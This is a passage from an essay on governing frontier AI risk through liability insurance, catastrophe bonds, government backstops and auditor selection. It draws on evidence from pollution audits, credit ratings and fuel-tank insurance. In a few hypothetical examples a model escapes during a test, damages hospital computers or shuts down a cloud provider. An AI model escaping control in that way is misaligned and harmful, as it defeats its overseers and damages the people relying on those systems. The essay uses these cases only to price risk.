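- Losses from AI across the whole industry pass a threshold. This avoids disputes about which developer was responsible, but makes careful developers share the cost of careless ones' accidents.

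For example, a bond that paid once an AI took control of 10,000 outside computers would pay nothing if the AI disabled 9,000 hospital computers, but would pay in full if it spread harmlessly to 11,000 computers. Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside when a measurable event occurs and having a court later confirm that the developer was liable.

The bonds would be small at first. Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want a return of 10–14% for taking such an uncertain risk. If five developers paid $10 million each, the $50 million would support $350–500 million of cover. They think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, which would still be a small fraction of the losses from a $100 billion disaster.

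Reti and Weil also argue that safer practices would make even human extinction less likely. They may be right, but the price of the bonds would not reflect that risk, because investors have no reason to ask for a higher return to cover a disaster that nobody would survive.

### The backstop for terrorism

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. Many then stopped covering terrorism or charged far more for it. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

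Congress responded in 2002 with a law that made insurers offer the cover but promised to share their losses. An insurer now pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. Above that, the government pays 80% and the insurer 20%, until total losses reach $100 billion in a year. If an insurer with $5 billion of such premiums had a $3 billion loss, it would pay the first $1 billion and $400 million of the rest, and the government would pay $1.6 billion. The insurer would still lose a lot if it had misjudged the risk.

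Each year the Treasury also makes insurers estimate what a hypothetical attack would cost them, according to AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. The scenario may combine physical attacks with cyberattacks on data centres. Trout suggests a similar duty for AI insurers. He finds that insurers price dangers reasonably well once they have thought of them, but do badly with those they overlook. The government could ask every insurer, at little expense and without any new backstop, what it would owe if an escaped model shut down a large cloud provider.

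*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposes adapting this kind of backstop for frontier developers. They would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring smaller losses, and the federal government would reinsure the worst ones. This would give developers less reason to prevent a catastrophe at a rival than Friedman's plan, under which they would pay for one another's worst disasters.

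### Whether a cap or backstop subsidises danger

If the law limits what an industry pays for an accident, the industry has less reason to prevent accidents that would cost more than the limit. Suppose AI developers had a liability cap of $16 billion, similar to the nuclear industry's, and a 1% chance each year of a $100 billion accident. The cap would spare them and their insurers $84 billion if the accident happened, an expected saving of $840 million a year.

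Trout replies that a cap makes premiums cheaper and does little harm if it is high enough, because beyond a certain level of damage, higher liability hardly changes spending on safety. This is plausible for cheap precautions, which would be worth taking under almost any cap, but less plausible for expensive ones. If $300 million of precautions a year would halve the 1% risk, they would save society an expected $500 million but save the people paying for the accident only $80 million under the cap.

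Trout (2024) gives a second reply in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, arguing that governments cannot credibly promise to refuse help to the victims of a huge disaster or to let an essential industry collapse. Taxpayers therefore already provide developers with a free backstop, and a formal programme could at least charge developers for it.

That is a good argument for a backstop that charges according to risk, but existing ones do not. The American terrorism programme charges insurers nothing in advance. The nuclear programme charged each plant a fee based only on its maximum power, so running a plant more safely did not lower its fee.

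### The government as insurer

Trout's 2024 paper proposes a government insurer that developers would have to pay before each large training run, with the fee set to match the risk. The fee would depend on the computing power used, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and on experts' estimates of how likely various disasters are. If experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.1%, the fee would be $1 billion.

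The government would estimate how bad each disaster would be, and a regular survey, mostly of independent experts, would supply the probabilities. Developers would also have to take part, since they know things outsiders do not. They could say how dangerous they thought a system was without revealing how it worked.

To reward honest answers, the survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. An answer then earns a bonus if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

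*information score = log(actual share of respondents ÷ predicted share)*

Suppose respondents predict that 20% of them will put a disaster's probability above 1%, and 35% actually do. That answer scores log(35 ÷ 20), or about 0.56. The opposite answer, which 65% gave and 80% were predicted to give, scores about −0.21. People tend to think their own view is more common than others think it is, so an honest answer gives them the best chance of a bonus if most other people are honest too.

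Developers would want to understate the risk to reduce their fees. Trout proposes leaving out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, and fining developers that collude. Each developer would then have a reason to exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees, but including a large majority of independent experts would limit the effect.

The method rewards experts for honesty rather than accuracy, so if they all sincerely made the same mistake, they could still collect their bonuses while taxpayers paid for the disaster. But it is one of the few designs that would charge developers for a risk of extinction, because they would pay the fee before any disaster happened.

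Setting that part of the fee would be very hard. American regulators often value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would add $80 billion to the fee, and a one-in-a-billion chance would add $80 million. An extra $80 billion would stop almost any training run, while an extra $80 million would hardly matter to a large developer, and no survey could reliably tell the two probabilities apart.

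Some of the fees would pay for safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they found most useful, and the government would top up the money using a formula called quadratic financing:

*total funding = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²*

If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would get $16 million, of which $12 million would be public money. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the project would get no public money. This formula favours research that several developers need, though developers could cheat by agreeing to support one another's projects.

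### Damages for near misses

Weil has proposed that courts use punitive damages to charge developers for uninsurable risks, which would not require a new government insurer. When a developer causes a smaller harm that could easily have been part of something much worse, the court would add damages for the larger risk.

Suppose a model escapes during a test and does $2 million of damage to a hospital's computers. The court decides that running the test so carelessly created a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm from that chance is $100 million, so the developer would owe about $100 million in punitive damages on top of the $2 million. The developer would then have a reason to prevent the disaster even though it could never pay for the damage.

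Trout raises several objections in his 2024 paper. Courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages would be acceptable, and the award in this example is 50 times the ordinary damages. Some catastrophes may also have no smaller accidents that resemble them. Juries' estimates would vary wildly, and developers might see better lawyers as a safer investment than better safeguards.

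Trout's point about juries is serious, but his own plan also relies on somebody's guess about the chance of a catastrophe. Weil's courts would at least have a real accident to examine, but they would act only after the public or the victim had found out about it, which would give developers a strong reason to conceal near misses. Insurers might have little reason to prevent near misses, because several states, including California and New York, do not let them pay punitive damages for their customers.

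## Does it matter who picks and pays the auditor?

An auditor that cares only about money will be lenient if being strict would cost it more in lost fees than leniency would cost it in penalties. In symbols, leniency pays when

*q · F > d · L*

Here *F* is the future fees the auditor hopes to earn from the client, and *q* is how much strictness raises the chance of losing them. *L* is the value of the auditor's licence, and *d* is the chance that a regulator catches a lenient auditor and takes the licence away.

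Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer pays its auditor $20 million a year and the auditor hopes to keep the job for five years, so the total fees, *F*, are $100 million. Being strict raises the auditor's chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, which costs it $30 million on average. The auditor's licence is worth $200 million.

| Who chooses the auditor | Chance of catching leniency | Expected fees lost by being strict | Expected penalty for leniency | What pays better |
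| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | 10% | $30 million | $20 million | Leniency, by $10 million |
| The developer | 20% | $30 million | $40 million | Strictness, by $10 million |
| Someone else | 10% | $0 | $20 million | Strictness, by $20 million |

Licensing is meant to make the penalty large enough to deter lenient audits. In this example, it succeeds if the regulator catches more than 15% of lenient auditors. If the developer doesn't choose the auditor, a strict auditor doesn't lose fees, so a much weaker regulator would be enough.

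The table leaves out the cost of careful work. Suppose a thorough audit cost $25 million more over the five years than a superficial one, and a superficial auditor had a 10% chance of losing its licence. An auditor that the developer could not dismiss would still save $5 million by being superficial. The formula also leaves out conscience, gratitude and unconscious bias. Research on pollution, local government, credit ratings and accounting gives some idea of how much these things matter in practice.

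### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring many heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the factory chose and paid. The system already had many of the rules that supporters of licensing want. Auditors needed a state certificate, renewable every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor that filed false reports.

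These rules did not work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but visiting a typical textile plant three times and testing the samples properly would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors apparently made up at least some of their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They left about half under the old system and randomly chose the rest for a new one, which ran for two years and had four parts:

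1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

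Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

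Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Six months after the last audits, the plants under this system polluted on average 0.21 standard deviations less than the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

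The way the regulator penalized plants probably explains this pattern. The regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding a limit, but it often did so, or threatened to, when pollution was more than ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore had the most serious consequences for the worst polluters.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new system. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

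The experiment cannot show how much random assignment contributed, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once and Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat visits, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings, or take a bribe from the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract clients even with repeat visits.

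Two findings hint at the effects of some other parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants in that system had been falling, then jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that auditors became more truthful. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants in the old system after engineers had recently checked one of their clients there. But the researchers did not randomise either change, so something else might have caused the improvement. Both findings concern checking and rewarding accuracy, so they don't show the effect of selection alone.

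Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors to plants, so that neither the auditors nor officials can influence the match. The plants still pay, but at a fixed price.

### Choosing without paying, and paying without choosing

An Italian reform comes closer to isolating the effect of who picks the auditor. Every Italian town must have its budget audited, and until 2012 the mayor effectively chose the auditor. The national government then began drawing auditors at random from a list, while the rules on their pay and duties stayed the same. Each town switched when its current auditor's three-year term ended, so some switched up to three years before others for reasons unrelated to their finances. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022) uses this difference in timing to compare towns that had switched with towns that had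 not.

The new auditors had far fewer ties to the town. The share who lived there fell from 31% to less than 1%, and the share that towns reappointed for a second term fell from 57% to 1%. Towns increased their budget surpluses by about 8% and their debt repayments by about 9% without cutting spending, mainly by collecting property tax from people who had been avoiding it.

The effects were stronger where the last auditor a town chose had been in a first term and could still be reappointed. The formula predicts this, because an auditor in a final term has no future fees from the town to lose. Vannutelli calls this evidence only suggestive.

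Besides changing who chose the auditor, the reform prevented towns from keeping an auditor they liked and brought in almost 14,000 new auditors. In small towns, the newcomers produced most of the improvement. Larger towns could draw only auditors with previous municipal experience, yet their finances improved too, so new auditors cannot be the full explanation. Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of audit reports. Because Italian municipal auditors advise on budgets as well as check them, some of the gain may have come from better advice.

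The laboratory experiment in *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* separates selection from payment more cleanly. Participants played auditors and judged a supplier's working practices from unclear evidence, for real money. Auditors whom the supplier both chose and paid were more lenient, especially when the evidence looked bad. Auditors whom the supplier paid but did not choose were no more lenient than others. The lenient auditors seem to have been returning a favour, as they had not persuaded themselves that the supplier was behaving well.

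Professional auditors with contracts worth millions may behave differently from participants in a laboratory game. But the result fits Gujarat's decision to let plants keep paying for audits. It also suggests that refusing a developer's fees, as METR does, may address the less important part of the conflict of interest, since evaluators can still feel grateful to a developer for inviting them.

### Credit ratings and the 2008 crisis

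Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower, or the bank that arranges the debt, usually chooses and pays the agency. Before 2008 the agencies gave their top grade to many complicated securities built from home loans, and later downgraded many of them to below investment grade.

Rating these complex securities was very profitable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024), it brought in 53% of Moody's revenue by early 2007. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee found that revenue at the three largest agencies rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007.

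The bad ratings alone do not prove that fees made the agencies lenient. The agencies expected house prices to keep rising, as many respected observers did, and their models used little data from periods of falling prices. Comparing how the agencies treated different clients is more informative. In *Structured debt ratings*, Efing and Hau (2015) found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business, even after allowing for differences in credit risk. The favours were largest for very complex deals and during the credit boom.

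The agencies maintained that their errors were confined to these complex products. Herpfer and Maturana tested this in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (2025), using ordinary company loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. On one such loan, a downgrade from A to A- would have cost Disney up to $225,000 a year in extra interest. If agencies judged only the risk, this cost should not have affected their decision.

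A one-standard-deviation increase in the cost of a downgrade made rating agencies about 26% less likely to downgrade the borrower. The effect was stronger for clients likely to be more profitable. It persisted after a crash in commodity prices, when the affected companies could hardly have hidden their problems, so the agencies were probably favouring their clients rather than being fooled by them.

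Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's later reached large settlements with the US government over their mortgage ratings, and both promised to keep business concerns out of their judgements. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that this reduced the favouritism, which stayed about the same from 2001 to 2016. Perhaps the settlements did little to deter the agencies because they thought nobody would catch them over ordinary loans, where a slightly generous rating is hard to prove wrong.

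### The board that never assigned a rating

In 2010 the US Senate passed a plan to stop issuers of complex securities from choosing which agency rated those securities first. A new Credit Rating Agency Board would have chosen an agency from an approved group. Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the weaker final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, told the SEC to study the idea and then put it into practice unless the SEC decided that another system would serve investors better.

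The rating agency DBRS objected that a central system for hiring agencies was "neither necessary nor appropriate". In December 2012 the SEC's staff set out three options, which the law firm Orrick summarised: assign the agencies, improve an existing programme that helps other agencies publish unsolicited ratings, or change how agencies earn money. Speakers debated all three at the SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable* in May 2013, and the SEC then dropped the matter.

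The staff had found a weakness in the plan, because an issuer that disliked its assigned rating could hire a second agency and advertise the higher rating. A frontier developer could likewise publish a more favorable evaluation alongside the official audit. That would matter less if only the official audit had legal consequences, but customers and journalists might not distinguish between the two.

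Congress also tried to increase the penalty for bad ratings, with even less success. The Dodd-Frank Act made agencies legally liable for serious misstatements when an issuer included their ratings in its official documents. The three largest agencies responded by opposing the use of their ratings in documents for asset-backed securities, which threatened to shut down that market. The SEC then suspended the requirement indefinitely, and the Congressional Research Service reported in 2024 that the suspension was still in effect.

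Licensed AI auditors could make a similar threat if only two or three firms offered the service, though the FRONTIER Act would already protect them from most lawsuits.

### When company-paid ratings work

Ratings that companies pay for can still be good. Investors used to pay for bond ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and S&P followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch.

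When Moody's charged companies for rating their bonds and S&P did not, Moody's gave higher ratings. After S&P also began charging companies, its ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, and the gap disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. Jiang and colleagues conclude that paying for ratings gave companies bargaining power.

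But higher ratings can also be better informed. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studies the same change and finds that agencies paid by companies improved, relative to those paid by investors, in how accurately and how early they predicted defaults. This is probably because companies share more confidential information with agencies they hire. The two findings are compatible, since agencies could have learned more about their clients and still given the most valuable ones the benefit of the doubt.

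Even before 2008, ratings of company bonds reportedly did not fail as ratings of mortgage securities did, although issuers chose and paid the agencies for both. Company bonds were simpler, and investors could compare their ratings with a long record of defaults. That record apparently limited the agencies' leniency, though Herpfer and Maturana's results show that some remained.

Making someone else pay can also introduce a new bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports preliminary evidence that when investors pay for ratings, analysts lean towards ratings that suit those investors' existing positions. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were presumably better at noticing it.

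### Accounting after Enron

The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act left the choice of auditor with the company but tried to make leniency less attractive in several ways:

- Auditors may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, which reduces the fees they risk by being strict.
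- A committee of independent directors hires and dismisses the auditor, so managers cannot directly punish it for a harsh report.
- The partner who leads an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years.
- A new oversight board registers auditors, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year.

The formula shows why the consulting ban might help. If strictness raised the chance of losing Enron by 30 percentage points and Andersen hoped for five more years of business, strictness would have cost it an expected $78 million with consulting fees and $37.5 million without them. The ban would have roughly halved Andersen's incentive to be lenient, but the remaining incentive would still have been large.

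The effect of each rule is hard to isolate because Congress introduced them together and for every listed company, leaving no similar group under the old rules for comparison. Three former SEC chairmen had wanted companies to change their whole audit firm regularly, but Congress did not require it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Vannutelli judges that limits on how long auditors could serve achieved little in America because so few firms dominate the market.

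Changing auditors often may even do harm. The Isenberg School of Management reports that mandatory rotation made auditors less sceptical in a laboratory experiment by Piercey, one of its professors, and colleagues. Other studies link longer service to better audits, but Piercey points out that this may be because good auditors keep their clients longer.

Frontier developers could easily copy the rule about independent directors. The White House accord already calls for an independent board committee, and that committee, rather than the managers who want to release a model, could hire the auditor. But this would probably help less than it does in accounting, because directors represent shareholders. Shareholders are the main victims of false accounts, but they might profit from a lenient audit of a model that endangers outsiders.

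### How far the evidence applies to frontier AI

| Setting | Clients | Can someone check the auditor's answer? | How soon errors show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gujarat's factories | Hundreds | Yes, by measuring again | Days or weeks |
| Italian towns | Thousands | Partly, from budgets and tax records | Months or years |
| Company bonds | Thousands | Yes, by counting defaults | Years |
| Mortgage securities before 2008 | Many deals, but some issuers brought far more business than others | Hardly, until house prices fell | Years, then all at once |
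| Listed companies' accounts | Thousands | Partly, by inspecting the auditor's work | Often years |
| Frontier AI | About five | Facts about safeguards, yes; the chance of a catastrophe, hardly | Months for small accidents, perhaps never for a catastrophe |

Because there are so few frontier developers, each one is as valuable to its auditor as the biggest issuers were to the rating agencies. The credit rating results suggest that such clients get the most lenient treatment, particularly when the product is complicated. Of the industries in the table, mortgage securities before 2008 are probably the closest match to frontier AI.

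Slow feedback also weakens licensing. Suppose the regulator in the opening example caught only 2% of lenient auditors, because most lenient audits were not followed by an accident. The expected penalty would fall to $4 million, and the auditor's licence would have to be worth more than $1.5 billion to outweigh the $30 million in fees. Taking the choice away from the developer would remove that $30 million incentive to be lenient, but the auditor would still have a reason to do superficial work because it would rarely be caught.

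Someone would therefore need to check the auditors as well as assign them. Repeat visits like those in Gujarat would work for parts of an AI audit. A second auditor could recheck a random sample of factual findings, such as which computers a monitor covered, and the regulator could pay the first auditor more for accuracy. The second auditor could also repeat an attack on a safeguard, although the result might depend on the attackers' skill. Estimates of the chance of a catastrophe could not be checked this way. The Italian results give some hope that how auditors are selected also affects their judgements, since the auditors there did much more than take measurements.

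Together, the studies make it likely that an auditor chosen by the developer would be more lenient than one chosen by somebody else. There is weaker evidence that being paid by the developer matters when the developer cannot change the amount or stop paying. Nobody has measured either effect on AI evaluators, so their size is unknown. They could be small among evaluators who joined the field because they worry about AI, or large once auditing becomes an ordinary business with investors and sales targets.

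Assigning auditors also has drawbacks that might be greater in AI than elsewhere. In a later version of her paper, Vannutelli found that random assignment brought larger benefits when the auditors had more expertise. Italy had more than 150,000 registered accountants, but only a few organisations can examine a frontier model properly. An assigned auditor might also learn less, because a developer has less reason to confide in an auditor it did not choose. The bond agencies seem to have obtained better information from the companies that hired them, so an assigned AI auditor would need a legal right to information that a developer might give voluntarily to an auditor it chose.

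## Do insurers make their customers safer?

An insurer has some bargaining power that an assigned auditor lacks, because it can refuse to cover a developer that hides information or ignores advice. But it can also charge a higher premium instead, which would help compensate the victims of an accident but do nothing to prevent it. Insurers in other industries have both refused coverage and charged more.

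### How an insurer can reduce risk

Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, list seven ways in which liability insurers influence their customers. They set prices by risk, choose whom to cover, write conditions into contracts, handle claims, advise on prevention, pay for research, and deal with regulators. These methods need different things in order to work:

| What the insurer does | Example | What it needs |
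| --- | --- | --- |
| Charges safer customers less | Cheaper cover for newer fuel tanks | A way to see who is safer, and a discount larger than the cost of being safer |
| Leaves the customer to pay part of each loss | A deductible | A customer that still exists, and can pay, when the claim arrives |
| Sets conditions, and refuses cover if the customer won't meet them | Cyber insurers that require a second login step | A way to check, and no rival selling the same cover without the condition |
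| Inspects or monitors | Devices that record how people drive | Access, expertise and a premium large enough to pay for the work |
| Pays for research | The car insurers' crash tests | A large enough share of the savings, or other insurers to split the cost |
| Lobbies for stricter rules | The car insurers' campaign for compulsory airbags | Rules that would cut its own claims, and officials who will listen |

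An insurer can also refuse to pay a claim if the customer broke the terms of the policy. This punishes carelessness, but under a liability policy it could leave the victims without compensation.

An insurer can profit from making its customers safer, even though less risk eventually means smaller premiums. It gains most from improvements made after it has fixed the price. Suppose an insurer charges a developer $1.3 million to cover expected claims of $1 million, then spends $100,000 on an inspection that halves them. Its expected profit for the year rises by $400,000, although the developer will want a lower premium next time. Trout summarises other reasons from the insurance literature for insurers to promote safety. Large companies buy insurance partly for the safety advice, and a customer's willingness to accept inspection helps the insurer identify safer customers.

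### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The best evidence that insurers can prevent accidents comes from American gas stations. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks, either by buying at least $1 million of private cover or by joining a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up nearly identical funds, which charged the same fee for a new fibreglass tank as for a rusting steel one.

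By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois rescued its fund by raising its fuel tax. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used this difference to compare leaks from about 236,000 tanks in the three states over 14 years.

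| State | Insurance after mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | Private, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because new federal standards were coming into force. But Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's. Yin and colleagues estimate that Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

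The premiums gave owners a good reason to choose safer tanks. *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?*, the researchers' summary published by the Cato Institute, gives one large insurer's prices. A year's cover cost $185 for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A corrosion-proof double-walled tank cost about $2,600–3,000 more to buy than a basic steel one. Over 30 years, the double wall saved more than $5,300 in premiums (in present value at 5% interest), whereas it would have saved nothing under a flat fee.

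About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout, many of which got rid of old tanks. The rest came from unusually leaky stations closing. Roughly the same share of stations closed in both states, so private insurance did not reduce leaks simply by closing more of them.

Michigan might have seen a larger fall even without private insurance, because it had more old tanks to fix. Among the stations that stayed open, those in Michigan had started with nearly twice as many tanks over 20 years old as those in Illinois, and federal law required owners to protect old tanks against corrosion by the end of 1998. The gap between the two states narrowed in 1996, well before that deadline, which suggests that insurance did make a difference. But the number of active stations dropped abruptly just after the deadline in Illinois and not in Michigan,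 so part of the effect of private insurance was probably to bring forward improvements that owners would soon have had to make.

Owners might also have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because failing to report a suspected leak could cost $11,000 a day and a buyer would normally test a site's soil first. Still, only one state in the study changed its system, and they wanted to see the result confirmed in the nine other states that later closed their funds.

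The study also compares two kinds of insurance, so it can't show whether insured owners were more careful than uninsured ones. Uninsured owners might well have been less careful. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) point out in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that small firms can escape fines for a leak by declaring bankruptcy. A premium is harder to escape because the owner pays it before anything leaks.

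The R Street Institute's *Insurance markets in environmental regulation* cites a larger estimate, that there were about 35% fewer leaks after a switch to private insurance than otherwise expected. It concludes that private regulators can outperform public ones. The Michigan case doesn't really support that, because Michigan's insurers worked alongside a public regulator. State inspectors visited 30–40% of sites a year in both Michigan and Illinois.

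An insurer could also learn most of what it needed to know about a tank from a form listing the tank's age and material. It would learn much less about a frontier developer's safeguards from a questionnaire.

### Boilers, drivers and oil wells

Supporters of insurance often cite steam boilers. In 1866, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began inspecting the boilers it insured, and explosions became much rarer over the following century. But manufacturers also built better boilers and states adopted safety codes, so the decline alone does not show how much the inspections contributed.

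The evidence from car insurance is mixed. Trout cites a study by Jin and Vasserman of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in the hope of a discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once they were monitored. But Cohen and Dehejia found strong evidence in 2004 that having car insurance made people drive less carefully. Both findings can be true, because insurance can weaken the incentive to take care and monitoring can restore some of it. Neither shows whether a monitored driver with insurance is safer than a driver without insurance.

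For judgment-proof companies, Trout cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling as evidence that requiring insurance can improve outcomes.

Trout also concludes from studies of pollution that insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution, but to have reduced small, frequent pollution only slightly or even increased it. This pattern would be encouraging for frontier AI, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because Trout counts the fuel-tank studies as evidence about catastrophes. The average leak cost $125,000 to clean up, and his own threshold for a catastrophe is $100 million. The best-measured success of insurance, in reducing fuel-tank leaks, therefore involves a common and fairly cheap kind of accident.

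### Insurers that left the risk alone

Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders or others sue a company's managers. The insurer has money at stake and could insist on better management, much as an AI insurer could insist on better safeguards. However, the law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found in 2006 that these insurers priced the risk but rarely monitored the companies. Trout cites their work as an example of insurers failing to take steps that could have limited misconduct.

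A likely reason is that managers choose the policy but the company pays for it, so managers may prefer a higher premium to an insurer that watches them. An AI developer could make the same choice. Suppose a developer expects to earn $100 million a week from a new model, and its insurer offers to cut the premium by $20 million if it delays the release for two weeks of extra tests. The developer would give up $200 million to save $20 million, so it would pay the full premium and release the model.

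Insurers can also reduce their customers' liability without reducing the harm. Shauhin Talesh studied insurance against claims by employees and found in 2015 that insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued, and did much less to promote fair workplaces. Trout considers this the most serious way regulation by insurance can fail. If either $1 million spent on lawyers or $3 million spent on better safeguards would cut expected claims by $5 million, an insurer would save more money by hiring the lawyers. The victims would be no safer and would find it harder to win compensation.

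Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in 2025 that cyber insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging information about security failures from coming out. This reduces the customer's liability but makes another breach more likely, because people learn less from the last one. An AI insurer might likewise advise a developer not to let METR investigate an accident, since victims could use the report in court.

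Cyber insurers require some useful precautions, such as a second login step. But Talesh and Bryan Cunningham found in 2021 that new technology and data had changed how insurers advertised and priced their policies, with only a minimal and largely symbolic effect on how insurers behaved.

Cyber insurance has usually made money. The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32.4% of their premiums, partly because policies had exclusions and low payout limits. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and premiums then rose too. Insurers can stay profitable by limiting coverage and raising premiums, even if their customers become no harder to hack.

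### Private regulators or damage control

Scholars who know these cases well still disagree about whether they show that insurers make customers safer. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue make the case for insurers in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*. They argue that good regulation depends on information about how people behave, and that government regulators generally have no advantage in getting it. Regulators are also not paid according to their results, whereas an insurer loses money if it misjudges a customer's behaviour, so it has a reason to collect information and use it well.

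Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that this greatly overstates what insurers do. In their view, most of the tools in the table above exist to limit the moral hazard that insurance creates. Deductibles, conditions and inspections make insured customers more careful, but those customers may be no more careful than they would have been without insurance.

The deductible illustrates their point. Suppose an insured developer with a fixed premium could halve a 1% chance of a $100 million claim by spending $400,000. If it had to pay the first $10 million of any claim, that spending would save it only $50,000 on average. The deductible would have to reach $80 million before the spending was worthwhile, which would leave the developer with little insurance. Trout replies that even small deductibles can have a large effect, because people don't respond to costs in strict proportion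 to their size. The studies he cites for this are mostly about health insurance, and a large company may weigh expected costs more carefully than a patient does.

Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that competition discourages insurers from investing in safety. Suppose an insurer spends $1 million developing a better way to test a customer's security, which cuts that customer's expected claims by $400,000 a year. The insurer would need two and a half years to get its money back. But after one year, a rival that spent nothing on research could offer the now safer customer a lower premium. If the customer switched, the first insurer would have lost $600,000.

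There is some evidence that insurers make their customers safer. Trout cites research on Swiss building insurance which found that insurers with a monopoly invested more in preventing losses. Abraham and Schwarcz also accept that specialised insurers can be quite effective at reducing losses, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to.

The Michigan results show that insurance priced by risk worked better than insurance with a flat fee. Both sides would expect that, so the results don't settle the argument. A test of Abraham and Schwarcz's claim would have to compare insured companies with similar uninsured ones that could afford to pay for the harm they caused.

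### Trout's two-step test

In a 2025 article, Trout tries to explain why insurers succeed in some industries and fail in others. He states that his employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, did not fund the research, and he credits support from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative.

In this test, Trout first asks what makes companies too careless without insurance. If liability law and the market already make them careful, an insurer has little to improve. Trout then asks whether insurers would have the means and the motive to make companies more careful.

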